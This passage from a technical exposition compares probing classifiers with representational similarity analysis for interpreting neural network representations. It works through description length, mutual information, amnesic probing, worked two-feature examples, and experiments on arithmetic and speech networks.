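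In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags without help, both of them train the same probe on those tags, and she uses it to send the next portion. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. With *K* possible tags and portions that end at the positions $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the length of the message is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

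where *x* stands for the representations, *y* for the tags and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ tags. If a few examples are enough to learn the regularity, almost the whole message is cheap. In the alternative, the *variational code*, Alice does send the probe's weights, so a simple probe costs less than a complicated one.

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's data and tasks. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real part-of-speech tags (93.7%), so accuracy wrongly suggests that the embeddings encode the random tags better. Description length, measured with the online code, gave the expected order, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer the difference was much larger, at 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. The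 variational code also pruned unnecessary units during training. On that layer it cut the probe's hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on the embeddings, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight and description length in none.

Later work still uses the idea. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) repeats the advice to interpret a probe's accuracy together with its complexity.

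RSA has no optimiser, random seed or training split, so two people who run it on the same stimuli with the same choices get the same score. This is a clear advantage over an ordinary probe. But RSA has no equivalent of the penalty that description length places on a complicated probe. A hypothesis matrix copied from the layer's own distances would score 1 and explain nothing. A researcher who tries twenty matrices and reports the best one has also fitted the hypothesis to the layer, only by hand. Writing the matrix down in advance protects against this, but readers usually have to trust that the researcher did so.

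### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between reading a property out of a representation and learning the task. In their view, a probe should estimate the *mutual information* between the representation *R* and the tag *T*:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's average cross-entropy per tag can't be lower than $H(T\mid R)$, and a poor probe's will be higher. The best probe therefore gives the closest estimate, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is, which is the opposite of Hewitt and Liang's advice.

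An awkward consequence of the argument is that a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and nothing about the network. BERT computes its representations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two sentences receive exactly the same representations, they can't contain less either, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. BERT's representations would then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text, and so would those of a network with random weights.

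Pimentel and colleagues also trained real probes, which are imperfect. In eleven languages, they compared a multilingual BERT with fastText embeddings, which represent each word without its context. They estimated that BERT held more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. For dependency labels, such as *subject* and *object*, BERT was ahead in all eleven, but never by more than about 12% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT's estimate for parts of speech was 4.2% lower than fastText's. The theory rules this out, and the paper attributes it to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. So in practice a probe's success reflects how easily it can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues leave a proper definition of this "ease of extraction" to future work. Description length is one candidate.

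None of this applies directly to RSA, because an RSA score does not estimate information. In the toy layer, multiplying the first unit by 10 loses no information, and a linear probe could adjust by dividing one weight by 10. But the RSA score for the letter *a* rises from −0.30 to almost 1, and the score for part of speech falls from 0.97 to −0.47. A perfect encoding of the sentence can thus have any number of geometries. Which one a network has learned is a real fact about the network, but it may be unimportant, since the next layer could also divide that unit by 10.

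### Labels and whole trees

Classifiers work best when the answer is one of a few labels, which a syntax tree is not. Hewitt and Liang therefore had the probe predict which other word each word depends on. It makes these predictions separately, so they may not form a tree. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had its own fixed rule: it attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

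The simplest probe for this task, a bilinear probe, found 89.0% of the real attachments, and a probe with a hidden layer found 92.3%. However, the second probe also got 93.0% of the random attachments right, so its selectivity was negative. Researchers tend to use larger probes for complicated structures, but larger probes are also the most likely to have learned the task themselves. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a non-linear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the structure is missing.

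Probes can target entire structures. In *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to output the whole syntax tree as a sequence of brackets and labels. *Bird's Eye* (2021) instead estimates the mutual information between representations and a complete linguistic graph, although this is difficult when the vectors are long.

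RSA has the advantage of comparing whole trees directly, using a tree kernel, so no probe has to predict them. However, the researcher must decide in advance which trees count as similar, whereas a probe would learn suitable weights in training.

### Presence and degree

Probe accuracy is a poor measure of how strongly a representation encodes a property because scores bunch near the ceiling. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% to 97.2% accuracy from both of ELMo's contextual layers and from a version of ELMo with untrained contextual layers. Differences this small can depend on the random seed. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first contextual layer scored higher than the second with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%). Description length clearly separated the layers with all five seeds they tried.

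An RSA score is graded and does not reach its ceiling just because a property is easy to decode. But it has no fixed scale. Lepori and McCoy compare scores between hypotheses only within one set of sentences. They do not compare scores for sentences containing prepositional phrases with scores for sentences containing relative clauses, because the difference in structure would make the scores hard to interpret.

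### What remains without training

Lepori and McCoy's study also shows that an untrained method leaves researchers many decisions. They gave the two nouns in each sentence the same grammatical number, so that verb agreement could not reveal which one was the subject. They chose a vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, took BERT's last layer because it depends most on context, and measured dissimilarity with Spearman's coefficient. They give reasons for these choices, but different choices could have produced different scores.

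Niu and colleagues found a case where such assumptions accounted for most of the result. They re-examined *perturbed masking*, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020 to get syntax trees out of BERT without training a probe. The method measures how far the representation of one hidden word moves when a second word is hidden too. This distance is the second word's impact on the first. An algorithm then cuts the sentence in two so that the words within each part have the greatest average impact on one another, and repeats this on each part until the tree is complete.

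The obvious baseline for English is a right-branching tree, which groups each word with everything after it, as in (*my* (*dog* (*is cute*))), and requires no knowledge of the sentence. On a 0-to-100 scale of agreement with annotators' trees, BERT's trees scored 58.0 on short newspaper sentences and 42.1 on a second newspaper test set, while right-branching trees scored 56.7 and 39.8. When Niu and colleagues replaced BERT's vectors with random ones, the algorithm still scored 51.6 and 29.7. On the short sentences, BERT's trees agreed much more with right-branching trees (78.6) than with the annotators' trees (58.0).

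They conclude that the algorithm itself contains assumptions about what trees look like, and that Wu and colleagues focused too much on avoiding training. They propose ablation instead. They trained their bracket-writing probe on several sources of information, including BERT's vectors and part-of-speech tags, then removed one source at a time. If the probe does worse without BERT, BERT must have contributed something, whatever else the probe learned. By this test, BERT contains important syntactic information, but not enough to reproduce whole trees.

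The reappraisal is a reason for caution about claims like the one in *Probing the Latent World* (2026), which turns representations into discrete symbols without labels and says this resolves the problem of the probe's own contribution "by design". The same caution applies to RSA, but there the risk comes from the hypothesis, since random vectors would not give RSA a high score on distinct stimuli. A matrix of tree distances may resemble a matrix of word positions, sentence lengths or shared words, which are RSA's equivalent of the right-branching tree. A positive score for syntax is therefore weak evidence of syntax until the researcher has scored these simpler matrices too.

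### Encoding and use

A network may encode a property without using it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT by removing properties and seeing how its predictions changed. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the representations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT's output layer to predict words from the altered representations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

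Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. This figure is high because the words were visible in the input. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions, which is out of 768.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
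| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe finds the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but BERT predicts words just as well after this information is deleted. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting the property hurt word prediction. The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for coarse parts of speech, where deleting the property did far more harm than deleting random directions. The evidence is weak for dependency labels, because deleting them removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and hardly any network would work after losing that many.

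The finding about phrases also has limits. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting the two phrase properties did lower accuracy slightly, by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Interventions can also show that a network does use a feature. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes work in which researchers manipulated a language model's linear feature for verbal uncertainty, and the uncertainty the model expressed changed as well.

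Like an ordinary probe, RSA measures properties of a network's representations but not what the network does with them. Lepori and McCoy's definition of "encodes", for example, refers only to correlations between dissimilarities. An RSA score is no evidence that a property dominating the distances in a layer is more likely to matter than one that a probe can barely find, though this might seem plausible.

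Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared what probes find with how models behave. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and measured how much of each sentence's dependency tree the probes recovered. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of very similar sentences, with one grammatical sentence in each pair. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

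None of the three probes significantly predicted which models would do well on BLiMP. The structural probe explained about 5% of the variation between models, after adjustment for chance, and the probe that identified each word's head explained none. Agreement between words like *himself* and the nouns they refer to was the only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena to show a significant relationship. Even this may be spurious, because a control probe unrelated to syntax also predicted performance on one phenomenon, irregular word forms. Agarwal and colleagues then compared whether the probe found a link that should matter, such as the one between a subject and its verb, with whether the model chose the right sentence. On three of four difficult test sets, the two results matched only 40–60% of the time for most models.

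The paper's claim that probing does not predict performance "at all" is too strong for the comparison between models. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Several models also belong to the same families, which makes the effective sample smaller. The mismatches on individual links are better evidence that the probes miss something about how models choose.

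Agarwal and colleagues computed no RSA scores, so their result is not evidence that RSA does better than probes. Two of their three probes are structural probes. RSA would make a similar comparison without first fitting a transformation, and there is no obvious reason why the unfitted distances should predict behaviour better. Testing this would require using RSA to score the same 32 models against tree matrices. Even if those scores correlated highly with BLiMP, it would remain unclear whether the models use the syntax in those layers or better models simply do well on both measures.

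## Why can a feature be fully decodable and barely affect the correlation?

In the four-word example, a probe could detect perfectly whether a word contained a certain letter, but the RSA score for that letter was −0.30. The score is negative because there are only four words, but it would have been low with any number of words. A layer that encodes just two features is simple enough that both effects can be calculated exactly.

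### Two features of unequal strength

Suppose every stimulus has two independent features, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The layer has two units with activations 3*a* and *b*, so a stimulus with *a* = +1 and *b* = −1 has the representation (3, −1). A probe for *a* can classify every stimulus correctly from the sign of the first unit, and a probe for *b* can do the same from the sign of the second.

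Two stimuli that differ in *a* are 6 apart on the first unit, which adds 36 to their squared Euclidean distance. A difference in *b* adds only 4. Let $D^a_{ij}$ be 1 if stimuli *i* and *j* differ in *a* and 0 otherwise, and define $D^b_{ij}$ in the same way. These are the usual 0/1 hypothesis matrices for the two features, and the layer's matrix is a weighted sum of them:

$$d_{ij}=36\,D^a_{ij}+4\,D^b_{ij}$$

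With many stimuli, half of all pairs differ in *a*, half differ in *b*, and the two kinds of difference are independent. Each hypothesis matrix then has a variance of 1/4 over the pairs, and the layer's matrix has a variance of (36² + 4²)/4 = 328. The covariance of the layer's matrix with $D^b$ is 4/4 = 1, and with $D^a$ it is 36/4 = 9. The RSA scores are therefore

$$r_b=\frac{1}{\sqrt{328\cdot\frac14}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{82}}\approx 0.11,\qquad r_a=\frac{9}{\sqrt{82}}\approx 0.99$$

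Squaring the distances turns a strength ratio of 3 to 1 into a score ratio of 9 to 1. Plain Euclidean distance would bring the scores closer together, at 0.96 and 0.22, but *b* would still look minor even though the layer encodes it perfectly.

### How high can a score go?

The same calculation works for any number of independent, balanced features on separate axes. If feature *m* has strength $s_m$, its variance share is $p_m=s_m^2/\sum_l s_l^2$, and its score is

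$$r_m=\frac{s_m^2}{\sqrt{\sum_l s_l^4}}=\frac{p_m}{\sqrt{\sum_l p_l^2}}$$

In the example, *a* has 90% of the variance and *b* has 10%. The squared scores of all the features add up to 1 (here 81/82 + 1/82), so one feature's score can rise only if another's falls. If a layer encodes *k* features equally strongly, each scores $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.32 for ten features and 0.10 for a hundred. A score of about 0.1 may therefore mean that another feature is much stronger, as with *b*, or that the layer encodes a hundred features equally strongly.

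The variance share alone doesn't determine the score either. It also matters how the rest of the variance is distributed:

| Source of the other 90% of the variance | Score of a feature with a 10% share |
|---|---|
| One other feature | 0.11 |
| Nine other features of equal strength | 0.32 |
| Independent Gaussian noise, spread evenly over 768 other units | 0.91 |

In the last row, the unrelated variation is spread over hundreds of units, so its contributions to a squared distance average out. It adds nearly the same amount to every pair's distance, which barely affects the correlation. The score drops when unrelated variation is concentrated in a few directions, such as a single dominant feature. A researcher who suspects such a feature can regress the layer's distances on several hypothesis matrices together, which would recover the weights 36 and 4 in the two-feature layer.

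### Why four stimuli can reverse the sign

Many experiments cross two features in a 2 by 2 design, with one stimulus for each combination. The two-feature layer then gives six pairs:

| Pair, as (*a*, *b*) | Squared distance | Hypothesis for *a* | Hypothesis for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) and (+, −) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (−, +) and (−, −) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (+, +) and (−, +) | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| (+, −) and (−, −) | 36 | 1 | 0 |
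| (+, +) and (−, −) | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| (+, −) and (−, +) | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The four pairs that differ in *b* are 22 apart on average. The two pairs that share *b* are 36 apart on average, because their stimuli have to differ in *a*. So the score for *b* is −0.41, even though the layer places stimuli with different values of *b* further apart when everything else is equal. The score for *a* stays at 0.99.

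In a larger set, some pairs of stimuli share both features. Their distance is 0, which brings the average distance for pairs that share *b* down to about 18, below the average of 22 for pairs that differ in it. With equal numbers of all four combinations, the score for *b* rises from −0.06 with 8 stimuli to 0.01 with 12, 0.08 with 40 and 0.10 with 100.

*Dog*, *cat*, *run* and *walk* also form a 2 by 2 design that crosses part of speech with the letter, which explains the correlation of −0.30. In a large vocabulary with the same geometry, the letter's correlation would be roughly 0.2.

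Centring the matrices removes this artefact. It converts the squared distances into inner products measured from the average stimulus (the inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching activations). The stimulus (+, +) has inner products of 10 with itself, 8 with (+, −), −8 with (−, +) and −10 with (−, −). A layer that encoded only *b* would give 1, −1, 1 and −1. Multiplying these term by term gives 10 − 8 − 8 + 10 = 4, and the other three stimuli give the same sum. After scaling, the score for *b* is 1/√82 again, even with four stimuli. The calculation can include the diagonal because its cells are no longer always zero.

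*Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that RSA with such a centring step is largely equivalent to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of how similar two networks' representations are. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) states the result for both linear and non-linear variants. The equivalence is useful beyond small designs because it connects RSA scores to linear decoding.

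### One readout and many

The inner products between all pairs of representations form a table that statisticians call the *second-moment matrix*, *G*. As Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show, it determines both the distances and how well a linear probe can do. If the representations are the rows of a matrix *U* with *P* columns, one for each unit, then

$$G=\frac{UU^\top}{P},\qquad d_{ij}=G_{ii}-2G_{ij}+G_{jj}$$

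where the distances are squared and divided by *P*. Now let **f** be a list with the value of some feature for every stimulus. If the noise is equal in all directions, the quality of the best linear readout of that feature depends only on $\mathbf f^\top G\,\mathbf f$, which measures how much signal the readout has to work with.

This quantity is nine times as large for *a* as for *b*, but a probe may be almost as accurate for *b* as for *a*. If both units had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe for *b* would still be right 97.7% of the time, and a probe for *a* would almost never be wrong. With much more noise, the accuracy for *b* would drop first.

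Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte also compare RSA with *encoding models*, which work in the opposite direction from probes and predict each unit's activity from the features. If the weights are free, an encoding model tests only whether some combination of the features could account for the activity. A model with the features *a* and *b* would fit the layer (3*a*, *b*) and the layer (*a*, 3*b*) equally well. Researchers usually regularise the weights by penalising large ones. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte point out that this amounts to an assumption about how strongly the layer encodes each feature, and that the assumption becomes part of the hypothesis. A regularised encoding model and RSA then both test predictions about *G*.

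On this view, the 0/1 matrix for *b* is also a hypothesis about *a*, since it gives *a* a strength of zero. In the layer, *a* has a nonzero strength, so 0.11 is a fair score for the whole hypothesis.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make the connection between similarity and decoding exact for comparisons of two networks. They choose a target, which is any list of one number per stimulus, and find the best linear readout of it from each network, with a penalty on large weights. Then they multiply the two readouts stimulus by stimulus and add up the products. The sum is large if both networks recover the target strongly and in the same way. Finally they average over random targets whose values are uncorrelated between stimuli and equally variable. Up to a constant, the average is

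$$\sum_{i,j}G^X_{ij}\,G^Y_{ij}$$

where $G^X$ and $G^Y$ are the centred second-moment matrices of the two networks. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this is CKA. Comparing two networks in this way thus averages over a great many decoding tasks at once, whereas a probe performs one.

Harvey and colleagues do not prove anything about hypothesis matrices, though they suggest that comparing readouts for one fixed target might suit hypothesis-driven work. The next step is an inference from their formula. Replace the second network with an imaginary one whose single unit has the activation **f**. Nothing except **f** can be read from it, so the average over targets collapses to a single task, and the scaled score is

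$$r_f=\frac{\mathbf f^\top G\,\mathbf f}{\mathbf f^\top\mathbf f\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2}}$$

The numerator is Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte's measure of how well a linear probe can do. The denominator grows with everything the layer encodes, whether or not it relates to **f**. For the two-feature layer, the formula gives 1/√82 for *b*, as before. If the formula holds, a feature can be easy to decode and still have a centred RSA score close to zero, because the score is a measure of decodability divided by a measure of everything the layer encodes.

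Strength matters so much because of the penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe can compensate for a weak feature by giving it a large weight. Canonical correlation analysis, another measure that fits Harvey and colleagues' framework, penalises the size of the readout's output instead of its weights. Applied to the two-feature layer in the same way, it gives *a* and *b* the same score, 1/√2 or 0.71. Each score is still below 1 because the layer also contains the other feature.

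Experimental evidence also suggests that RSA similarity depends on how strongly features are represented relative to one another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) measured how well one layer's representations can be reconstructed from another's using only rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, none of which can strengthen one feature relative to another. Across pairs of layers in image classifiers without convolutions, this measure accounted for 91% of the variation in RSA similarity and 94% of the variation in CKA. The layers (3*a*, *b*) and (*a*, 3*b*), for example, contain the same features at different relative strengths, and their RSA similarity is only 0.22.

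### Networks that learn an easy and a hard feature

The strengths 3 and 1 were arbitrary. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) examines what strengths training produces. The researchers trained small networks to report two features of the same input, a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one position. The hard feature was whether four other positions contained an odd number of ones (their sum modulo 2). The remaining 27 positions were irrelevant. Each network had four layers and a separate output for each feature, and the researchers analyzed the last layer before the outputs.

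The networks learned both features perfectly, even on inputs they had not been trained on. Both outputs are linear readouts of the layer under study, so both features are linearly decodable from it. Lampinen and colleagues predicted every unit's activation from the value of one feature and calculated how much of the total variance the predictions explained. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

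They did not score these layers against hypothesis matrices, but the formulas above give an upper bound. With variance shares of 50% and 5%, the hard feature can score at most about 0.10, however the rest of the variance is distributed. A researcher who found that score in an unfamiliar network might well conclude that the network had not learned the feature.

Lampinen and colleagues intervened in one trained network and found that it uses the 5% of variance that the hard feature occupies. They took the average difference between the representations of inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's output for that feature on every input, and it affected the output for the other feature only when the change was extremely large. The intervention worked for both the hard feature and the easy one.

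Other common summaries also miss the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the representations varied most, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. It rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

### Where the imbalance comes from

A linear probe can read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from a network with random weights, and the network learns the feature almost as soon as training starts. But the feature's share of the variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard feature fastest.

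To separate difficulty from learning order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It might first count the ones among the four positions, or detect particular combinations of them. Either method produces variation that is part of computing the hard feature but doesn't match its final value. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance all 16 possible patterns of the four positions explained together. In networks that had learned both features simultaneously, the easy feature still explained much more variance. In networks that had learned the hard feature first,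 the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more.

A hypothesis matrix that contains 0 for two inputs with the same final answer and 1 otherwise tests only for that answer. A second matrix could contain the differences between the inputs' counts, which run from 0 to 4, and might correlate with a layer even if the first does not. But the researcher has to know which four positions matter before writing either matrix.

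The variance a feature takes up depends on more than its difficulty. Of two equally difficult features, the one present in 10% of the training inputs took up less variance than the one present in 50%. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, features that the network had to report earlier in its output generally took up more. In networks trained with the popular optimiser Adam and a moderate amount of dropout, the hard feature took up slightly more variance than the easy one. In one set of experiments on image classifiers with residual connections, which carry information past some of the layers, shape took up more variance than colour, although the classifiers learned colour first. So a researcher can't simply correct RSA scores for a known bias towards easy features.

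### What happens when RSA compares such networks

Lampinen and colleagues then trained five networks on each of many pairs of features and used RSA, with Euclidean distances and Pearson's correlation, to compare the networks with one another. RSA often failed to show networks that computed the same two features as more alike than networks that computed different ones. For example, two networks that both computed a pair of modulo-2 sums could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

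In the follow-up paper, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. The networks trained on both looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. The two-feature layer shows the same pattern. Its matrix correlates at 0.99 with that of a layer encoding only *a* and at 0.11 with that of a layer encoding only *b*.

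But the hard-only networks did not look particularly similar even to each other. Unequal strength can't explain that, because two layers that encoded only *b* would correlate perfectly. More likely, each network computed the sum in its own way, and the different intermediate steps led to different distances. A hypothesis matrix for a hard feature has the same problem, because it can match only one of these patterns of distances.

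All of these networks are tiny and their inputs are artificial, which let the researchers know exactly what each one computed. Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent work on ImageNet classifiers with broadly compatible findings, but the imbalance could be much larger or smaller in a large language model. The experiments establish that a network can depend completely on a feature that barely affects the RSA correlation, but they can't establish how often this happens.

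### Is dominance worth measuring anyway?

A defender of RSA can reply that the method is right to give the easy feature a higher score, because that feature organises the layer and a researcher may want to know that.

There is good evidence that the tenfold difference in variance has consequences. In the intervention experiment, much smaller changes reversed the network's answers about the hard feature than about the easy one, so the hard feature may be more vulnerable to disturbance. Dominance also affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations to predict a label that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. The classifiers relied much more on the easy feature when both were highly predictive, but used the two about equally when both were only weakly predictive. Anyone building on a network's representations would therefore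 learn something from an RSA score that they could not learn from a probe's accuracy.

A measure that ignored variance and gave every direction equal weight would have a different problem. As the follow-up paper points out, the network with two outputs needs only two directions of its last layer to produce its answers, and the other directions are irrelevant to its behaviour. The measure would count each of those irrelevant directions as much as the hard feature.

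Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to the reply and accept that the differences in variance are real, but they object to inferring importance from variance. They also worry about a streetlight effect, in which researchers study the features that produce strong signals and overlook the rest. Causal experiments don't fully solve this, because researchers usually use correlational results to choose what to intervene on, so features missing from those results don't get tested.

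A feature can account for more of the variance without being more important to the network's task. The clearest evidence comes from learning order. Training the hard feature first increases its share of the variance, but the finished network performs the same task as one trained on both features together.

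## Do the two methods agree on the same activations?

The formulas for the two-feature layer show that a probe can read a feature perfectly while the RSA score for that feature stays close to zero. Several research groups have run both methods on the same networks, and their results show how much the methods differ in practice. Probe accuracy and RSA correlation are on different scales, so it makes more sense to ask whether the methods rank networks and layers in the same order and lead to the same conclusion about what training changed.

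### Arithmetic expressions

Chrupała and Alishahi's arithmetic expressions make a good test because the researchers decided what each network had to learn. Every network used the same kind of recurrent encoder, which updates a state of 128 numbers after reading each symbol in an expression. The state after the last symbol is the representation. One network learned to output the expression's value and another the depth of its syntax tree. A third, called infix-to-prefix, learned to rewrite the expression with the operators first, so that (6+2) becomes (+62). This task requires tracking the whole tree and all the digits, but not computing a value. A fourth encoder, the *untrained baseline*, kept its random starting weights.

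The probe was a regression that predicted the value or the depth from the representation. Its score is the correlation between predicted and true answers on expressions not used to fit it. The table shows the results for 2,000 expressions.

| Encoder | Probe, value | RSA, value | Probe, depth | RSA, depth | RSA, tree kernel (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.33 |
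| Trained on value | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Trained on depth | −0.03 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| Infix-to-prefix | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Both methods find value only in the network that had to compute it. They also rank the four encoders in the same order for depth, but their scores look very different. In the network trained on value, depth has a probe score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.05. This would be expected if the distances between activations in that network depend mostly on value and only slightly on depth.

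The probe scores 0.80 for depth on the untrained encoder. Deeper expressions are longer and tend to end in more closing brackets, and even a random recurrent network will probably reach a different state after a longer input. Training the network on value lowers the score to 0.70, which a researcher without this baseline might take as evidence that the network had learned about depth. The RSA score also falls, from 0.23 to 0.05. The two methods therefore agree about the effect of training, although only the probe finds much depth information in the trained network.

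### Why the tree score starts below zero

The untrained encoder has a score of −0.33 for the tree kernel, so pairs of expressions with more similar trees than average tend to have less similar representations than average. Chrupała and Alishahi explain the score by noting that the tree kernel's dissimilarities are mostly high and the encoder's mostly low. That can't be the whole explanation, because the overall level of a matrix doesn't affect the correlation.

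Expression length may explain the negative correlation. At λ = 0.5, the tree kernel gives (6+2) and (3+7) a dissimilarity of only 0.28, because their trees have the same shape. The longer expressions ((6+2)–(3+7)) and (4–(1–(5+7))) have trees of different shapes and a dissimilarity of 0.57. But the final state of an untrained recurrent network probably depends mostly on the last few symbols. The short expressions end in different digits followed by one bracket, while both long ones end in a 7 and several closing brackets. The network may therefore represent the long pair as more similar than the short pair. Enough such cases would make the correlation negative. Chrupała and Alishahi did not test this explanation, but comparing only expressions of the same length would.

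The untrained score is negative, which makes it harder to say how much the networks learned. Chrupała and Alishahi argue that the difference between the trained and untrained scores is a better estimate than the trained score alone, because learning first has to overcome the negative correlation. By this measure, the infix-to-prefix network gained 0.86. The network trained on value also gained 0.34, but its final score is only 0.01. It may have learned some syntax, or training may have only removed the pattern that made the untrained score negative. The scores fit both explanations, so reporting the trained and untrained scores side by side is safer than reporting only the difference.

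Chrupała and Alishahi point out that subtracting the untrained encoder's score from the trained encoder's is even riskier for probes. A probe may find the same information in both encoders in completely different forms, and the difference between the scores would then not show how training changed the encoder. Their fitted version of RSA has this problem too, since it gives even the untrained encoder a high positive score for the tree kernel.

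### Phonemes in speech networks

For speech, the choice of what counts as one stimulus matters as much as the choice of method. Chrupała and colleagues studied trained and untrained versions of three networks: a transformer that transcribes speech, a recurrent network that matches spoken captions with photographs, and a recurrent transcriber designed to resemble the caption network as closely as possible.

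They used representations at two scales. A *local* representation is the layer's activity at one time step, which covers a few milliseconds of sound. The local probe predicted the phoneme at that moment, and local RSA used a 0/1 matrix showing whether each pair of moments shares a phoneme. A *global* representation combines the activity over a whole utterance, in the simplest case by averaging it. The global probe predicted which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance, and global RSA used the edit distances between phoneme transcriptions.

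The two methods agree well on whole utterances. By both measures, phoneme information is strongest in the layers shortly before the last in the transformer, and in the third and fourth recurrent layers in the caption network. Both also clearly separate trained from untrained networks, and in the recurrent networks the difference appears from the early recurrent layers onward. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because the tests differed slightly, since edit distance depends on the order of the phonemes and the global probe ignores it.

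The two methods agree less on activations from single moments. In the transformer, the local probe did much better on the trained network than on the untrained one, but local RSA gave low scores for both. In the two recurrent networks, neither method separated trained from untrained versions well, because the probe already did well on the untrained versions and RSA found only weak correlations even in the trained ones.

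Chrupała and colleagues attribute the probe's success on untrained networks to the way these networks mix features across time. A random recurrent layer mixes the features of the current moment with those of earlier moments, and this context can help a linear probe. The mixing builds up from layer to layer, so the probe does better on higher layers. An untrained transformer mixes all time steps from the first layer on, so its probe scores stay flat across layers. Averaging an untrained recurrent network's activations over an utterance brings them close to zero, which leaves a global probe little information.

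They suggest that local RSA scores are low partly because a correlation with a very unbalanced 0/1 matrix has a restricted range. For example, if a language had 40 equally common phonemes, only one in 40 pairs of moments would share a phoneme. If similarities in the layer were normally distributed, the highest possible score would be about 0.37, even if every matching pair were more similar than every non-matching pair. If half of all pairs matched, the limit would be 0.80. A limit of 0.37 still leaves room for a gap between trained and untrained networks. The voice, the loudness and the neighbouring sounds probably also affect the distance between two moments, which would lower the score further.

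The high global RSA scores in the caption network could have another explanation. Similar photographs get similar captions, and similar captions share phonemes. A layer that encoded only what the photograph shows might therefore correlate with the phoneme transcriptions. To control for this, Chrupała and colleagues predicted the similarity of two transcriptions from the similarity of their photographs, then added the similarity of the layer's representations as a second predictor. They measured how much this reduced the error:

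$$R^2_{\text{partial}}=\frac{e_{\text{image}}-e_{\text{image+layer}}}{e_{\text{image}}}$$

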